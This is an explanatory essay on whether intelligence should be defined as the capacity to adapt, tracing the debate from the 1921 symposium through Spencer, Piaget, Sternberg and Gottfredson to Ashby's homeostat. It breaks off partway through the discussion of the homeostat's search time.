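# Defining intelligence as adaptation: the arguments for and against

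## Why is intelligence hard to define, and what should a definition do?

In everyday use, intelligence is the mental ability to reason well, learn quickly and cope with unfamiliar problems. Psychologists test for it, biologists look for it in other species and engineers try to build it, but they have not agreed on a definition. One long-standing proposal is that intelligence is fundamentally the capacity to adapt, meaning to change through experience in order to fit one's circumstances or reach one's goals better. Critics object that bacteria and thermostats also adapt, that experts can act intelligently without adapting to anything, and that adaptation may be a product of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. How serious these objections are depends largely on what a definition of intelligence is for.

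### A century of disagreement

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading investigators what they thought intelligence was, and published their replies as a symposium, *Intelligence and Its Measurement*. The reference publisher EBSCO counts fourteen contributors. Edward Thorndike defined intellect as the "power of good responses" where truth or fact is at stake. Lewis Terman chose abstract thinking, S. S. Colvin the capacity to learn, and Rudolf Pintner the ability to adapt adequately to relatively new situations. L. L. Thurstone chose the capacity to hold back an instinctive reaction before it has fully formed. These definitions describe different abilities. A dog can learn and can adapt to a new home, for example, but few people would credit it with much abstract thought.

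The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman again asked experts to define intelligence in 1986. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, summarize the result as two dozen experts giving two dozen definitions, but the experts agreed more than this count suggests. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, compared the two symposia and found learning and adapting prominent in both. Metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself, was new in 1986.

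The closest thing to a shared statement is a 1997 editorial by Linda Gottfredson, which 52 professors signed. They described intelligence as a very general ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Gignac and Szodorai object that this is a list of examples, which names some parts of intelligence without explaining what unites them.

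The largest collection is *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter. It contains 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Fourteen of the 71 contain some form of the word "adapt", so adaptation is a common theme but far from a consensus. Legg and Hutter nevertheless thought that many of the definitions, "suitably interpreted", come to the same thing, and they picked out three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent dealing with an environment, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. Some of the definitions need a lot of interpretation to fit. Terman's, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", mentions no environment or goal, and V. A. C. Henmon's includes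 "knowledge possessed", which a person could have without being able to adapt at all.

Researchers keep proposing new definitions of intelligence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a kind of computation and measures it with a single number. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, proposes "the lawful amplification of rare but valid futures". That is, an intelligent system makes outcomes likely that would otherwise hardly ever happen, while staying within the rules of the domain.

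### Where the disagreement comes from

Intelligence is hard to define partly because the word covers several abilities that are only loosely correlated. Thorndike wrote that a child who is the best of a thousand at multiplying two-place numbers mentally will not also be the best of the thousand at verbal puzzles. When the material changes from numbers to plants to moral issues, or the operation changes from memory to inference, the correlation between people's performances is always below 1.00. Thorndike expected this to hold even among people with identical training. But he also found the correlations high enough for a score on one kind of task to be a fair guide to the others. It is therefore tempting to use one name for all these abilities, but they aren't related closely enough to settle what the name means, so a psychologist who has to define intelligence in one sentence will put a favourite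 ability first.

People also use the word "intelligent" as praise, and different communities praise different things. Sternberg and Kaufman collected examples. The word for intelligence in Zimbabwe, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, especially in social relationships. Chewa adults in Zambia stress cooperativeness and obedience. In San Jose, California, Latino parents tended to put more weight on social competence, while Asian and Anglo parents and the schoolteachers put more on cognitive skill. The closer the parents' idea of intelligence was to the teachers', the better their children did at school, without exception among the groups. Disagreements about the definition are therefore partly about what to admire, which observation can't settle.

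Intelligence is also hard to define because the word has long been used to compare people with each other. Chen (2026) points out in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that this is still its main use, so anyone who calls one machine more intelligent than another seems to mean what we mean when we say it of two people. Comparisons between people can leave many assumptions unstated, because nearly everyone compared has hands, speech and a human sort of memory. Those assumptions start to matter when the comparison includes an octopus or a program. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* describes how scientists studying animal minds used human performance as the standard and often chose tasks that suit human strengths.

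Two archaeologists go further and doubt that there is anything to define. In *What is intelligent life?*, Desmond and Haslam call intelligence a label that humans give to a set of separate traits that helped their ancestors thrive. They argue that intelligence, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder. People see it, they say, when a problem is solved in a way they did not expect, and stop seeing it once they understand how it was done. A spider that plans a detour to its prey looks clever because we thought spiders could not do that. Having a word for intelligence does not guarantee that it refers to a single thing, just as having the word "phlogiston" did not guarantee that things that burn contain a special substance.

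This explains well how people apply the label, but it is weaker evidence that the label refers to nothing real. Judgements of warmth also depend on the observer. The same lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. Yet temperature turned out to be a single, very useful quantity, while phlogiston, the substance once thought to be released in burning, turned out not to exist. We can't tell from people's habits of judgement alone whether intelligence is more like temperature or phlogiston.

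### Definition, sign and measure

Temperature also helps separate three tasks that writers on intelligence tend to treat as one. The first is to say what temperature is, which physicists do in terms of the motion of molecules. The second is to identify its signs: ice melts, skin reddens, and mercury expands in a tube. The third is to measure it, which takes a rule for turning a sign into a number. For example, you can mark the mercury's height in freezing water as 0 and its height in boiling water as 100, then divide the distance between them into equal steps.

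A definition can do one of these jobs well and still fail at the others. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, compares thermometers filled with different liquids. They all agree at 0 and 100, because their makers fixed those points, but they differ in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

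When two thermometers disagree, it is hard to tell which is right. We can see only the height of the liquid, so we need a law that converts height into temperature. But to test that law we would already need to know the temperature, and the thermometer was our way of finding it. The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, got round this by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, whatever the true temperature was. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because their readings depended on the kind of glass. When an air thermometer read 350, two mercury ones read 360.5 and 354. Air thermometers holding air at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 of a degree. Later William Thomson, Lord Kelvin, defined temperature abstractly, through ideal heat engines that nobody can build, and worked out how to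 estimate the error of real gas thermometers. Over decades, scientists used better instruments to improve the theory, and the theory to improve the instruments.

Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test." This treats the measure as the definition, which Terman (1921) had already warned against in the symposium. Sternberg and Kaufman call the formula empty and circular. But Boring offered it as a narrow starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, and he admitted that the ordinary meaning of intelligence is much broader.

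According to Akbay in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, the extension did not come. Better thermometers improved the understanding of heat, which in turn led to better thermometers. Psychologists, however, refined IQ tests against teachers' estimates and other tests, without an independent theory of what the tests measured. The question of how to rank people replaced the question of what intelligence is. Defenders of testing can reply, correctly, that scores predict things outside the tests. Thorndike thought a boy's score would forecast his book-learning rather accurately, his thinking about machines or crops less so, and his dealings with people perhaps less still. But a forecast can be useful even when its maker doesn't know why it works, so this reply supports the tests more than it supports any definition.

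People can also read too much into a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Binet, who built the first IQ test with Théodore Simon, similarly acknowledged that their scale ranked children but did not measure their intelligence as a ruler measures a line.

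A sign of intelligence that works in one population can fail in another. In human children, skilled tool use develops together with planning, impulse control and counting, so it is evidence of those abilities. Desmond and Haslam warn against making the same inference about sea otters, since an otter that cracks shells with a stone may not be able to count. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of behaviour, which supplies a sign of thinking but leaves open what thinking is.

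Some psychologists now deliberately separate the general concept of intelligence from what researchers measure. In *Can we define Intelligence?*, a debate between Haier, Flynn and Sternberg (2016), Flynn argued for defining intelligence at both levels. Gignac and Szodorai do something similar. Their abstract definition of human intelligence is a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal by perceptual and cognitive processes. Their operational definition replaces the novel goal with a novel standardized task that has objectively correct answers. Having two definitions lets people criticize the tasks without rejecting the concept.

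Adaptation could fill any of these roles. Someone might claim that intelligence consists in adapting, that adapting is good evidence of intelligence, or that testing adaptation is the best way to measure intelligence. The second and third claims can be true even if the first is false.

### Judging a definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the most influential account of explication, his term for replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, he gave his fullest account in a 1950 book on probability, another word that experts had long argued about while meaning different things by it. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applied these four criteria to intelligence, and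 Chen later used them to compare six families of definitions, including adaptation to the environment.

Similarity means that people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. For example, everyday speakers once counted whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales, and this improved biology. Wang argues that a definition of intelligence should fit an average human being, or it is about something else. It should not fit only human beings, because that would rule out animal and machine intelligence by definition. It should also exclude ordinary sorting programs, which most people do not call intelligent. Chen gives an example that fails the similarity requirement completely, which is to define intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres. This definition is exact, simple and easy to test, but it has nothing to do with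 what people meant by intelligence.

Exactness requires rules of use clear enough to connect the concept with the rest of science. Wang therefore refuses to define intelligence through "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" unless someone defines those first. Chen also worries about words whose meanings shift between humans and machines. We can add more memory to a computer, but the phrase makes little sense when applied to a person, so a definition based on "memory" would mean different things for the two. Mathematics only partly solves the problem, because, as Wang notes, people still argue about how to apply the axioms of probability even though the axioms are perfectly precise.

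Carnap called a concept fruitful if it was useful for stating general laws. He again used heat as his example. "Warm" only sorts things into groups, "warmer than" puts them in order, and "25 degrees" lets physicists write equations. Wang, who wants to build intelligent machines, also wants a definition to guide that work by separating the features of human intelligence a machine needs from those it can do without. Chen concedes that only later science can settle whether a definition is fruitful, but looks for signs in the meantime, such as whether it leads to tests.

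Simplicity is the last criterion, used to choose among definitions that do equally well on the others. Wang values it because a simple concept is easier to use.

All of these are matters of degree, so a definition of intelligence can be better or worse but not strictly true or false. The ordinary concept has no exact boundary for a definition to match or miss, which is why it needs explication. Carnap concluded that we should ask whether a proposal is "satisfactory, whether it is more satisfactory than another one". Legg and Hutter similarly say it is hard to find an objective sense in which any one of the 71 definitions they collected is the correct one.

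We still can't define the word however we like. Once we have chosen a definition, claims that use it are either true or false. For example, whether people who adapt quickly to one kind of change also adapt quickly to others is a question of fact, whatever we decide to call intelligence.

The criteria can conflict, however. A simpler definition may be less fruitful, and a more exact one may depart from ordinary use. Wang compares the final choice to a weighted sum in which each researcher picks the weights. Wang used the four criteria to argue for a version of the adaptation view, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Chen used the same four and settled on the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. The criteria do not settle which definition is best, but they improve the argument because each side has to say where a rival definition falls short.

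The Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson made a more basic objection, that answering a philosophical question with a new concept is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such questions are puzzling only because ordinary language is vague, and that they disappear once stated precisely. Both are partly right about intelligence. "Is a bee intelligent?" may well have no answer until we specify what we are asking. But people who wonder whether a machine is intelligent often want to know something definite, such as whether it could handle a job nobody prepared it for. An exact definition that didn't help answer that question would change the subject.

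A single counterexample refutes a general claim in mathematics, but under this approach it only weakens a definition. If a definition of intelligence as adaptation counts thermostats as intelligent, it becomes less similar to the ordinary concept. Its defender can either tighten the definition or accept the loss and point to what the concept gains elsewhere, as zoologists did when they stopped classing whales as fish. With enough such losses, though, the definition is no better than the 100-metre one.

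### What "adaptation" can mean

Exactness applies to the defining word as well, and biologists, physiologists and psychologists use "adaptation" for quite different things.

A population can adapt through natural selection. Wild mice on black lava have dark coats and mice on pale sand have light ones because the better-hidden mice in each place left more offspring, not because any single mouse changed. A body can adapt within its own lifetime, as skin does when it tans in strong sun. An individual can also adapt by learning. In a Kenyan village that Sternberg and Kaufman describe, many children suffer from parasitic infections, and those who learn which herbal medicines to take have an advantage. Finally, an individual can stay mostly the same and change its surroundings, as people do when they heat a house instead of getting used to the cold. The *Encyclopedia Britannica* entry in Legg and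 Hutter's collection explicitly includes this last sense, since it describes adapting as changing oneself, changing the environment or finding a new one.

Confusing the different senses of "adaptation" can make the adaptation view look either obviously right or obviously silly. In 1921, Colvin wrote that "mental adaptability to environment" was in a very true sense what intelligence is, but he found the phrase too broad because it includes the instincts of ants, bees and wasps. Desmond and Haslam give an example that illustrates his concern. California ground squirrels chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur, which disguises their scent. They also freeze in front of oncoming cars, because natural selection fitted them to predators that notice movement. Both habits are products of adaptation in the evolutionary sense, even though freezing in front of cars gets squirrels killed.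 Helpful changes within one lifetime aren't always considered intelligent either, and tanning is an example.

It therefore makes sense to use "adaptation" alone for a change in a system that happens within its lifetime, results from experience, and helps it fit its circumstances or reach its goals better. A population's change through selection can then be called "evolutionary adaptation". Altering the surroundings also counts as adaptation if the individual learned to do it from experience. For example, someone who learns to light a stove has adapted, and the warm room is a result of that adaptation.

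An animal can be well fitted to present conditions without being able to cope with new ones. A koala is well equipped to live on eucalyptus leaves but has little else to eat if the trees disappear, whereas a rat eats almost anything and lives almost anywhere. People who equate intelligence with adaptation usually mean something closer to the rat's advantage, the capacity to adapt to circumstances the animal has not yet met. That capacity is much harder to observe than a good fit.

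## Why have psychologists and philosophers tied intelligence to adaptation?

In 1855, four years before Darwin published his theory of natural selection, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued in *The Principles of Psychology* that thinking is a more elaborate version of what every living body does to stay alive. Digestion and reasoning, he wrote, both consist of many different changes combined in a definite way, unlike the changes in a volcano or a glacier. But he thought this description left out what people look for in a living thing, which is a response that suits its situation. A man who isn't sure whether an animal is dead stirs it with a stick to see if it responds this way. Soda fizzes when someone drops it in acid, but the fizzing does nothing to preserve the soda. A spider rushes out when its web shakes gently and stays inside when it shakes violently, which gets it food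 and keeps it out of danger.

Spencer eventually defined life as "the continuous adjustment of internal relations to external relations". In one of his examples, a stag runs away when it smells a certain scent on the wind, which goes together with a hunter. The stag survives because the connection inside it, between smelling the scent and running, matches the connection outside it, between the scent and the hunter. Similarly, when a chemist learns how much of one element combines with another, connections in the chemist's thought match connections among substances.

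Spencer considered a possible counterexample, the storm glass, a tube of liquid whose crystals change shape with the weather. It seems to adjust to its surroundings. He replied that a change in the air causes a change in the crystals "and there it ends", as when wind moves a straw. With a living thing, the outside change starts two sequences at once, one in the surroundings and one in the organism. The scent leads to an attack, and it also causes a perception in the stag that leads to flight. On this account, life consists in the fit between the second outcome and the first, so the stag's response suits something that hasn't happened yet.

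Living things adjust to their surroundings to different degrees. A plant adjusts to light and moisture. A worm comes to the surface when it feels vibrations like those of a mole, but it ignores sights and sounds. A bird responds to far more, and a human also prepares for winter and traps prey too fast to chase. Spencer concluded that every form of intelligence is an adjustment of this kind, and that instinct, memory and reason are convenient names for parts of one process, with no sharp boundaries between them. The adaptation view therefore has an advantage over definitions that merely list abilities, because it explains why the abilities belong together.

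It also makes the definition extremely broad. Spencer's adjustment includes the growth of an embryo and the reactions an animal is born with, and much of it is therefore evolutionary adaptation or growth. In *First Principles*, a later book, he reserved the word "intelligence" for adjustment to outer relations that have become numerous and complex, but he didn't think this happened at any exact point. Deciding whether bees are intelligent requires a definition that excludes more.

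### Why "new" matters

In 1912, the German psychologist William Stern defined intelligence as "general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life". In a 1921 symposium, Rudolf Pintner similarly described it as the ability to adapt to "relatively new situations".

"New" excludes instinct, because the spider's ancestors had been dealing with shaken webs for millions of years. It also excludes memorized responses. Suppose that two cooks make the same excellent pie, one by following a memorized recipe and the other by understanding what heat does to pastry. We can't tell them apart by their pies until the oven breaks and they have only a pan and a stove. New situations help researchers study intelligence in the same way, because they separate people who can work out what to do from people who already had the answer.

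Pintner argued that someone who adapts well to new situations adjusts quickly and easily, which means breaking old habits as well as forming new ones. The cook who keeps reaching for the oven door has a habit that has stopped being useful. Pintner traced the capacity to adapt to how modifiable the nervous system is.

Stern's other qualification, "general", excludes someone who can handle any new chess position but can't cope when the trains stop running. The 1922 article *Intelligence?* calls the ability to solve new problems in one field specialized intelligence, and says that general intelligence depends on how large an area a person's ability covers.

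Colvin thought Stern's definition was too narrow because it put too much weight on problems and gave too little credit to animals that learn only by trial and error. He preferred to equate intelligence with the capacity to learn, and pointed out that the testers of his day already did this in practice. Vocabulary and arithmetic tests call for little ingenuity. They show what a person has learned, which is only a fair guide to how well that person learns if everyone taking the test had the same opportunities.

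This describes the tests well, but Colvin's version loses the distinction between a child's ability to learn and the child's opportunities to learn. A child with a large vocabulary may have learned quickly or may have had a house full of books, and the score is the same either way. Testing with new problems partly avoids this, although a problem that is new to one child may be familiar to another. Pintner's "relatively" allows for the fact that a problem can't be new in every respect, since nothing the child had learned before would then help.

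Stern is better known for a different idea, the intelligence quotient. Alfred Binet had subtracted a child's actual age from the child's mental age, the age at which an average child does equally well on the tests. *William Stern*, a recent article on his psychology, explains that Stern instead divided mental age by actual age. A ten-year-old who performs like an average twelve-year-old gets 1.2, which later testers would write as 120. The quotient shows how far ahead of other children this child is, but whether it shows anything about adaptability depends on what was in the tests. Psychologists could therefore use it without considering adaptability, even though Stern had defined intelligence as adaptability.

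### How a child adapts

Stern and Pintner described what an intelligent person can do but said little about how the person does it. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget tried to explain this, starting from biology. His 1947 book *La psychologie de l'intelligence* (reissued as Piaget, 2013) opens with a chapter on intelligence and biological adaptation.

Piaget's basic unit is the scheme, a pattern of action or thought that a child can repeat in different situations. Grasping is one of the earliest. Assimilation means applying a scheme the child already has to something. Accommodation means changing the scheme because the thing doesn't fit it.

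Imagine a one-year-old girl in a playpen with vertical bars. She can already reach through the bars, grab an object and pull it in, as she has done with a sock and a small ball. Now her father lays a long stick on the floor outside, parallel to the bars.

She treats the stick like the ball, taking it by the middle and pulling, but it jams against the bars because it is wider than the gap. This is assimilation, and so is her next attempt, when she pulls harder. Then the stick happens to tilt as she tugs, one end comes through, and she pulls the rest in. Her father puts it back outside. For the next few tries she still pulls first, and turns the stick only when it hits the bars. Eventually she turns it upright before it touches them. This change in her scheme, from reach, grasp and pull to reach, grasp, turn and pull, is accommodation. When her father leaves a wooden spoon outside the playpen,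 she turns the spoon too, so she is now assimilating new objects to the changed scheme.

The girl needed both processes to get the stick through the bars. Assimilation let her treat the stick like things she already knew, which gave her something to try, and accommodation let her change her approach when pulling failed. *The Elaboration of the Universe* (1955), the last chapter of the English translation of Piaget's book on how infants come to understand the world, describes the two as opposed at first. Assimilation makes the environment fit the child as she already is, while accommodation changes the child to fit the environment. Piaget identified intelligent adaptation with a balance between them. A child who rides a stick as a horse is mostly assimilating, because the stick's real properties hardly matter, while a child who copies her father's gestures is mostly accommodating.

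Piaget's account helps to explain why a situation has to be *relatively* new. The stick was similar enough to the ball for the girl to try grasping it, but different enough that grasping failed. His account also shows that adapting involves more than being moulded by one's surroundings. The girl learned from the bars only that pulling didn't work, and she had to reorganize her own actions to find something that did.

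However, the theory describes adaptation much better than it measures it. Almost anything a child does involves some assimilation and some accommodation, and we can see only the child's actions, not the schemes. An observer who knows how an episode turned out can nearly always describe it in Piaget's terms, but it's much harder to predict how long a particular child will keep pulling.

### Changing the surroundings

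People also adapt by changing their surroundings, and Robert Sternberg included this in his triarchic (three-part) theory of 1985. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, he defined intelligence as what the mind does when people purposely adapt to, choose or change the real-world surroundings "relevant to one's life". In Sternberg's terms, someone who can't concentrate in a noisy office might adapt by learning to work through the noise, shape the environment by persuading the manager to set aside a quiet room, or select a different environment by finding another job.

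One part of the theory deals with the mental processes behind such choices, including noticing a problem, choosing a strategy and checking whether it works. Another deals with experience, which includes coping with new tasks and making familiar ones automatic. A driver who no longer has to think about changing gear has more attention left for an unfamiliar road. The remaining part deals with how well people use these abilities to fit themselves to their actual circumstances.

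Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, notes that cockroaches have existed for about 300 million years, which makes them look like very successful adapters. His answer to this apparent counterexample is that they have little ability to change their environment (shaping) or find a better one (selecting). A simpler answer is that the species lasted through evolutionary adaptation, which tells us little about how much any one cockroach can learn.

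The phrase "relevant to one's life" matters just as much to Sternberg, because it means intelligent behaviour will look different in different places. In research among the Yup'ik in Alaska, he and his colleagues found that children could drive a dog sled between villages across miles of frozen tundra with no obvious landmarks, a trip that would have killed most of their teachers. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria found that Central Asian peasants did badly when asked to reason about imaginary situations, because they thought the questions were silly and refused to accept them. Sternberg thinks the underlying mental processes are the same everywhere, but that a test made for one way of life can miss them in another.

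Defining intelligence as adaptation makes it difficult to test, because a tester can't put everyone in the same environment, such as the tundra, the way they can give everyone the same number puzzle. *Modern Assessments* reports that nobody has turned the triarchic theory into clinical tests, because of measurement difficulties.

### Rising scores and unsolved problems

In his 2019 article Sternberg went further and argued that IQ tests largely miss intelligence in its original, biological sense. He called that sense adaptive intelligence and distinguished it from general intelligence, or *g*. Psychologists infer *g* from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

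His argument begins with the rise in IQ scores of about 30 points during the twentieth century, known as the Flynn effect after James Flynn. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* gives a consistent figure for the United States, a gain of 3 points a decade for about a century. A difference of 30 points is enough to separate an average person from roughly the top 2 or 3 percent.

If test scores measure intelligence, and intelligence is the ability to adapt, people should have become much better at looking after the conditions they depend on. Sternberg lists evidence that they have not. More than 95 percent of climate scientists agree that human activity is making climate change worse, yet carbon dioxide emissions reached a record high in 2018. He cites an estimate that climate change may kill more than 250,000 people a year in future decades, and another that links outdoor air pollution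 to about 4.2 million deaths a year already. People discovered antibiotics but then overused them until some no longer worked, and about 17 percent of the Amazon rainforest has disappeared in fifty years. Sternberg concludes that a society can gain much general intelligence without gaining adaptive intelligence, so the tests can't be measuring intelligence as adaptation.

The rise in IQ scores may overstate the rise in intelligence. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect* argues that higher scores show only that younger generations do better on similar standardized tests, not that they are smarter in practice. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that Austrian scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different abilities weakened. Scores have also levelled off or fallen in some countries. If part of the century's gain came from greater familiarity with abstract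 puzzles, it's less surprising that the gain didn't help with climate change. This possibility gives Sternberg another reason to distrust IQ as a measure of adaptation, but it also weakens the paradox, because general intelligence may not have risen by anything close to 30 points.

The list of failures is also selective. Over the same century, the world's population grew from under two billion to about six billion, and people in most countries began living much longer. By the usual biological standards, this is a great success. Sternberg worries that it won't last, and he may be right, but if the judgment depends on the future, we don't yet know how well humanity has adapted.

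A more basic difficulty is that the unsolved problems are collective. Each person in a fishing village may adapt cleverly by catching a few more fish, and together they may empty the lake. Sternberg replies that individual adaptation is a "biologically vacuous concept", since evolutionary biologists study adaptation in groups such as species. This isn't convincing, because biologists explain the dark coats of mice on black lava by the offspring that individual mice left, whether or not dark coats were good for the species. He is more convincing when he says that pollution and resistant bacteria also harm the individuals who cause them. But a factory owner who stops polluting pays the whole cost and gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

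### The defence of general intelligence

Linda Gottfredson, who wrote the 1997 editorial on intelligence, is among the firmest defenders of *g*. In *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003), she argued that the main empirical claims in an earlier book by Sternberg and his colleagues rested on selective reporting and an "illusion of evidence". She regarded what Sternberg calls practical intelligence as a collection of specific skills that people learn for specific settings, rather than a broad ability comparable to *g*.

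In *g Theory*, Gottfredson also objects to the term "adaptive intelligence", which some psychologists use for all the traits and behaviour that contribute to performing effectively. She agrees that these are important but thinks that calling them intelligence will confuse research. She defines intelligence as a maximal trait, meaning what a person can do in favourable circumstances, and many people work well below their maximum. On this view, unsolved problems are evidence of how people used their abilities, but only weak evidence of how much ability they had.

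Defenders of *g* also point to more than a century of research, summarized in *A Novel Approach to Measuring an Old Construct*, in which test scores predicted people's health and their success in education and work. Gottfredson found that higher *g* gives people the biggest advantage in complex tasks that they have to do correctly and independently, such as reading the instructions for a new medicine. Cutting the world's emissions is also complex, but nobody can do it independently. Gottfredson's findings therefore give little reason to expect that a rise in *g* would have solved the problems Sternberg raises, even if the rise was real.

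Sternberg accepts that test scores predict outcomes such as school grades and income, but denies that this settles what the tests measure. Height also predicts several kinds of success, and nobody calls it intelligence. Moreover, grades and income are outcomes that one kind of society happens to reward. Still, people who score well do tend to cope better with many of the demands they actually meet, and a theory of intelligence as adaptation has to account for that.

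Sternberg also asks why the ability to continue a number series should be better evidence of intelligence than the ability to think of ways to prevent a worldwide disaster. A tester can answer that performance on number series, like the height of the mercury in a thermometer, is useful only if it indicates something else.

Robert Sternberg's concept of intelligence has moved further from the ordinary one. The publisher's description of his 2021 book, *Adaptive Intelligence*, defines adaptive intelligence as the use of collective talent in service of the common good. By that definition, a brilliant engineer who builds a weapon capable of ending civilization would lack adaptive intelligence. Most people would say that the engineer was highly intelligent and used that intelligence to do something terrible, and they would lose a useful distinction if they couldn't say so. But we can reject this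 moral requirement and still think that intelligence is the capacity to adapt. Stern and Pintner required only that people adjust to new situations, whatever their goals.

### The argument from purpose

Spencer, Stern, Pintner, Piaget and Sternberg disagree about a good deal, but much of what they say supports one argument:

1. The world changes in ways that a creature's inborn responses and existing habits don't cover.
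2. Learning, reasoning and the other abilities that we call intelligent are for dealing with those changes.
3. We should define and measure a capacity by how well it does what it is for.
4. So "intelligence" should mean how well a creature can adapt to a changing world.

It is hard to deny that the world changes in this way. Sternberg defends the claim about purpose by asking, "What is intelligence for, if not adaptation?" People also use their minds for chess and pure mathematics, which help few of them to survive. But a supporter can reply that these are further uses of a capacity that exists because it helps creatures cope, just as people can dance with legs that evolved for walking.

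The disputed step is the one from purpose to definition, because what something is for may differ from what it is. Supporters can defend this step by pointing to other things we define by their purpose. A sundial and a quartz watch have no parts in common, but we call both clocks because both tell the time. If "intelligence" works the same way, we can apply the word to an octopus or a machine without first asking how much its insides resemble ours. Gottfredson could accept that intelligence helps people deal with a changing world and still reject this step, because in her theory *g* is a trait that people have, and coping well is one of the things it helps them do.

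## Why did engineers define intelligence as adaptation?

Engineers have a practical reason to define intelligence by what it does. If they had to build a machine capable of abstract thinking, which was Terman's definition of intelligence, it would be hard to know where to start or how to tell when the machine was finished. Suppose instead that the machine has to keep an aeroplane level, even if a mechanic connects the controls the wrong way round. The engineers can test this by watching the plane, and the machine doesn't have to resemble a human pilot. It clearly needs some way to change its own behaviour when that behaviour isn't working.

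Even so, most AI researchers chose other definitions. In the collection by Legg and Hutter, only four of the 18 definitions from AI researchers contain a form of the word "adapt". Marvin Minsky's definition, "the ability to solve hard problems", does not. Adaptation appealed particularly to engineers who took their ideas from biology.

### A machine that changes its own connections

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he set out to explain how a brain could be a machine and still learn. His main example was a kitten that encounters a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the fire, paw it, stalk it or walk almost into it. An experienced cat sits close enough to stay warm without getting burned, and moves when the fire grows or dies down. Ashby wanted to know what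 kind of machine could improve like this without anyone adjusting it.

He first needed to say what counted as an improvement. He called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the animal's essential variables within limits. These are the quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar, that must stay within a certain range for the animal to survive. Human blood sugar, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 percent. He rejected the idea that behaviour is adaptive if the animal responds correctly, because "correctly" could only mean "as the experimenter thinks it should".

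Shivering is adaptive by this definition, although nobody learns to shiver. Ashby therefore distinguished between using a mechanism and acquiring one. Someone who shivers in the cold is using a mechanism they already had, whereas the kitten acquires a new one. A thermostat also only uses the mechanism it has, so if someone wires it backwards, it will keep heating a room that is already too hot.

Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could acquire a mechanism. It has four units, each with a magnet on top that can swing to either side. The magnets' positions represent the essential variables, and the machine has to keep every magnet near the centre.

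Each unit produces an electric current that grows as its magnet moves away from the centre. The current flows to the other three units and pushes their magnets, which changes the currents they send back. The effect depends on the strength of each connection and the direction in which it pushes the magnet. With some settings, the pushes cancel out a disturbance and all the magnets return to the centre, while with others they make it worse and the magnets swing further and further out.

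A thermostat with bad wiring would be stuck at this point, but each unit of the homeostat has a switch with 25 positions, which give its connections different strengths and directions. Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers, so he had not designed any of them to work. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch moves to the next position, and it moves again every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. Together the four switches have 390,625 combinations.

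Ashby called this ultrastability. An ordinary stable system returns to its resting state after a disturbance. If an ultrastable system fails to return, it changes its own connections until it finds a stable arrangement. It doesn't need to identify which connection is at fault.

In one experiment, Ashby used a single unit and reversed its connection by hand. The magnet swung out, the switch moved once, and the magnet returned to the centre. When he reversed the connection again, three new switch positions failed before the fourth worked. He also joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, a change nobody had thought of while building the machine. The machine became unstable, then reached settings that made it stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, so the settings had fitted the new circumstances.

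This is what the engineer with the aeroplane needs. If a mechanic reverses the controls, an ordinary autopilot makes a small roll bigger until the plane crashes. A homeostat would make the roll bigger only until it passed the limit, and would then keep changing its connections until the plane levelled. Ashby also thought that ultrastability would save designers much work. To make an ordinary system of a thousand variables stable, they have to set at least a thousand quantities correctly, but an ultrastable system of the same size needs only about six specifications.

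### How long the search takes

Finding a good arrangement by chance can take a very long time. Ashby admitted that the homeostat doesn't improve gradually, as a puppy does when it learns to walk, because each new setting either works or fails. The homeostat also loses what it has learned, whereas a child who learns two times three still remembers two times two. If it adapts to one environment and then to another, it has to start again when the first one returns.

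The homeostat can avoid this if it finds a single setting that works in both environments, but such settings are rare. Ashby imagined a machine that takes an average of one second to find a setting that works in one environment, where each setting has a one-in-ten chance of working in any given environment. A setting has a one-in-a-hundred chance of working in two environments and a one-in-a-thousand chance of working in three. The average search for a setting that works in *N* environments therefore takes 10ᴺ/10 seconds, which is 100 seconds for three environments and 3.2 billion centuries for twenty.

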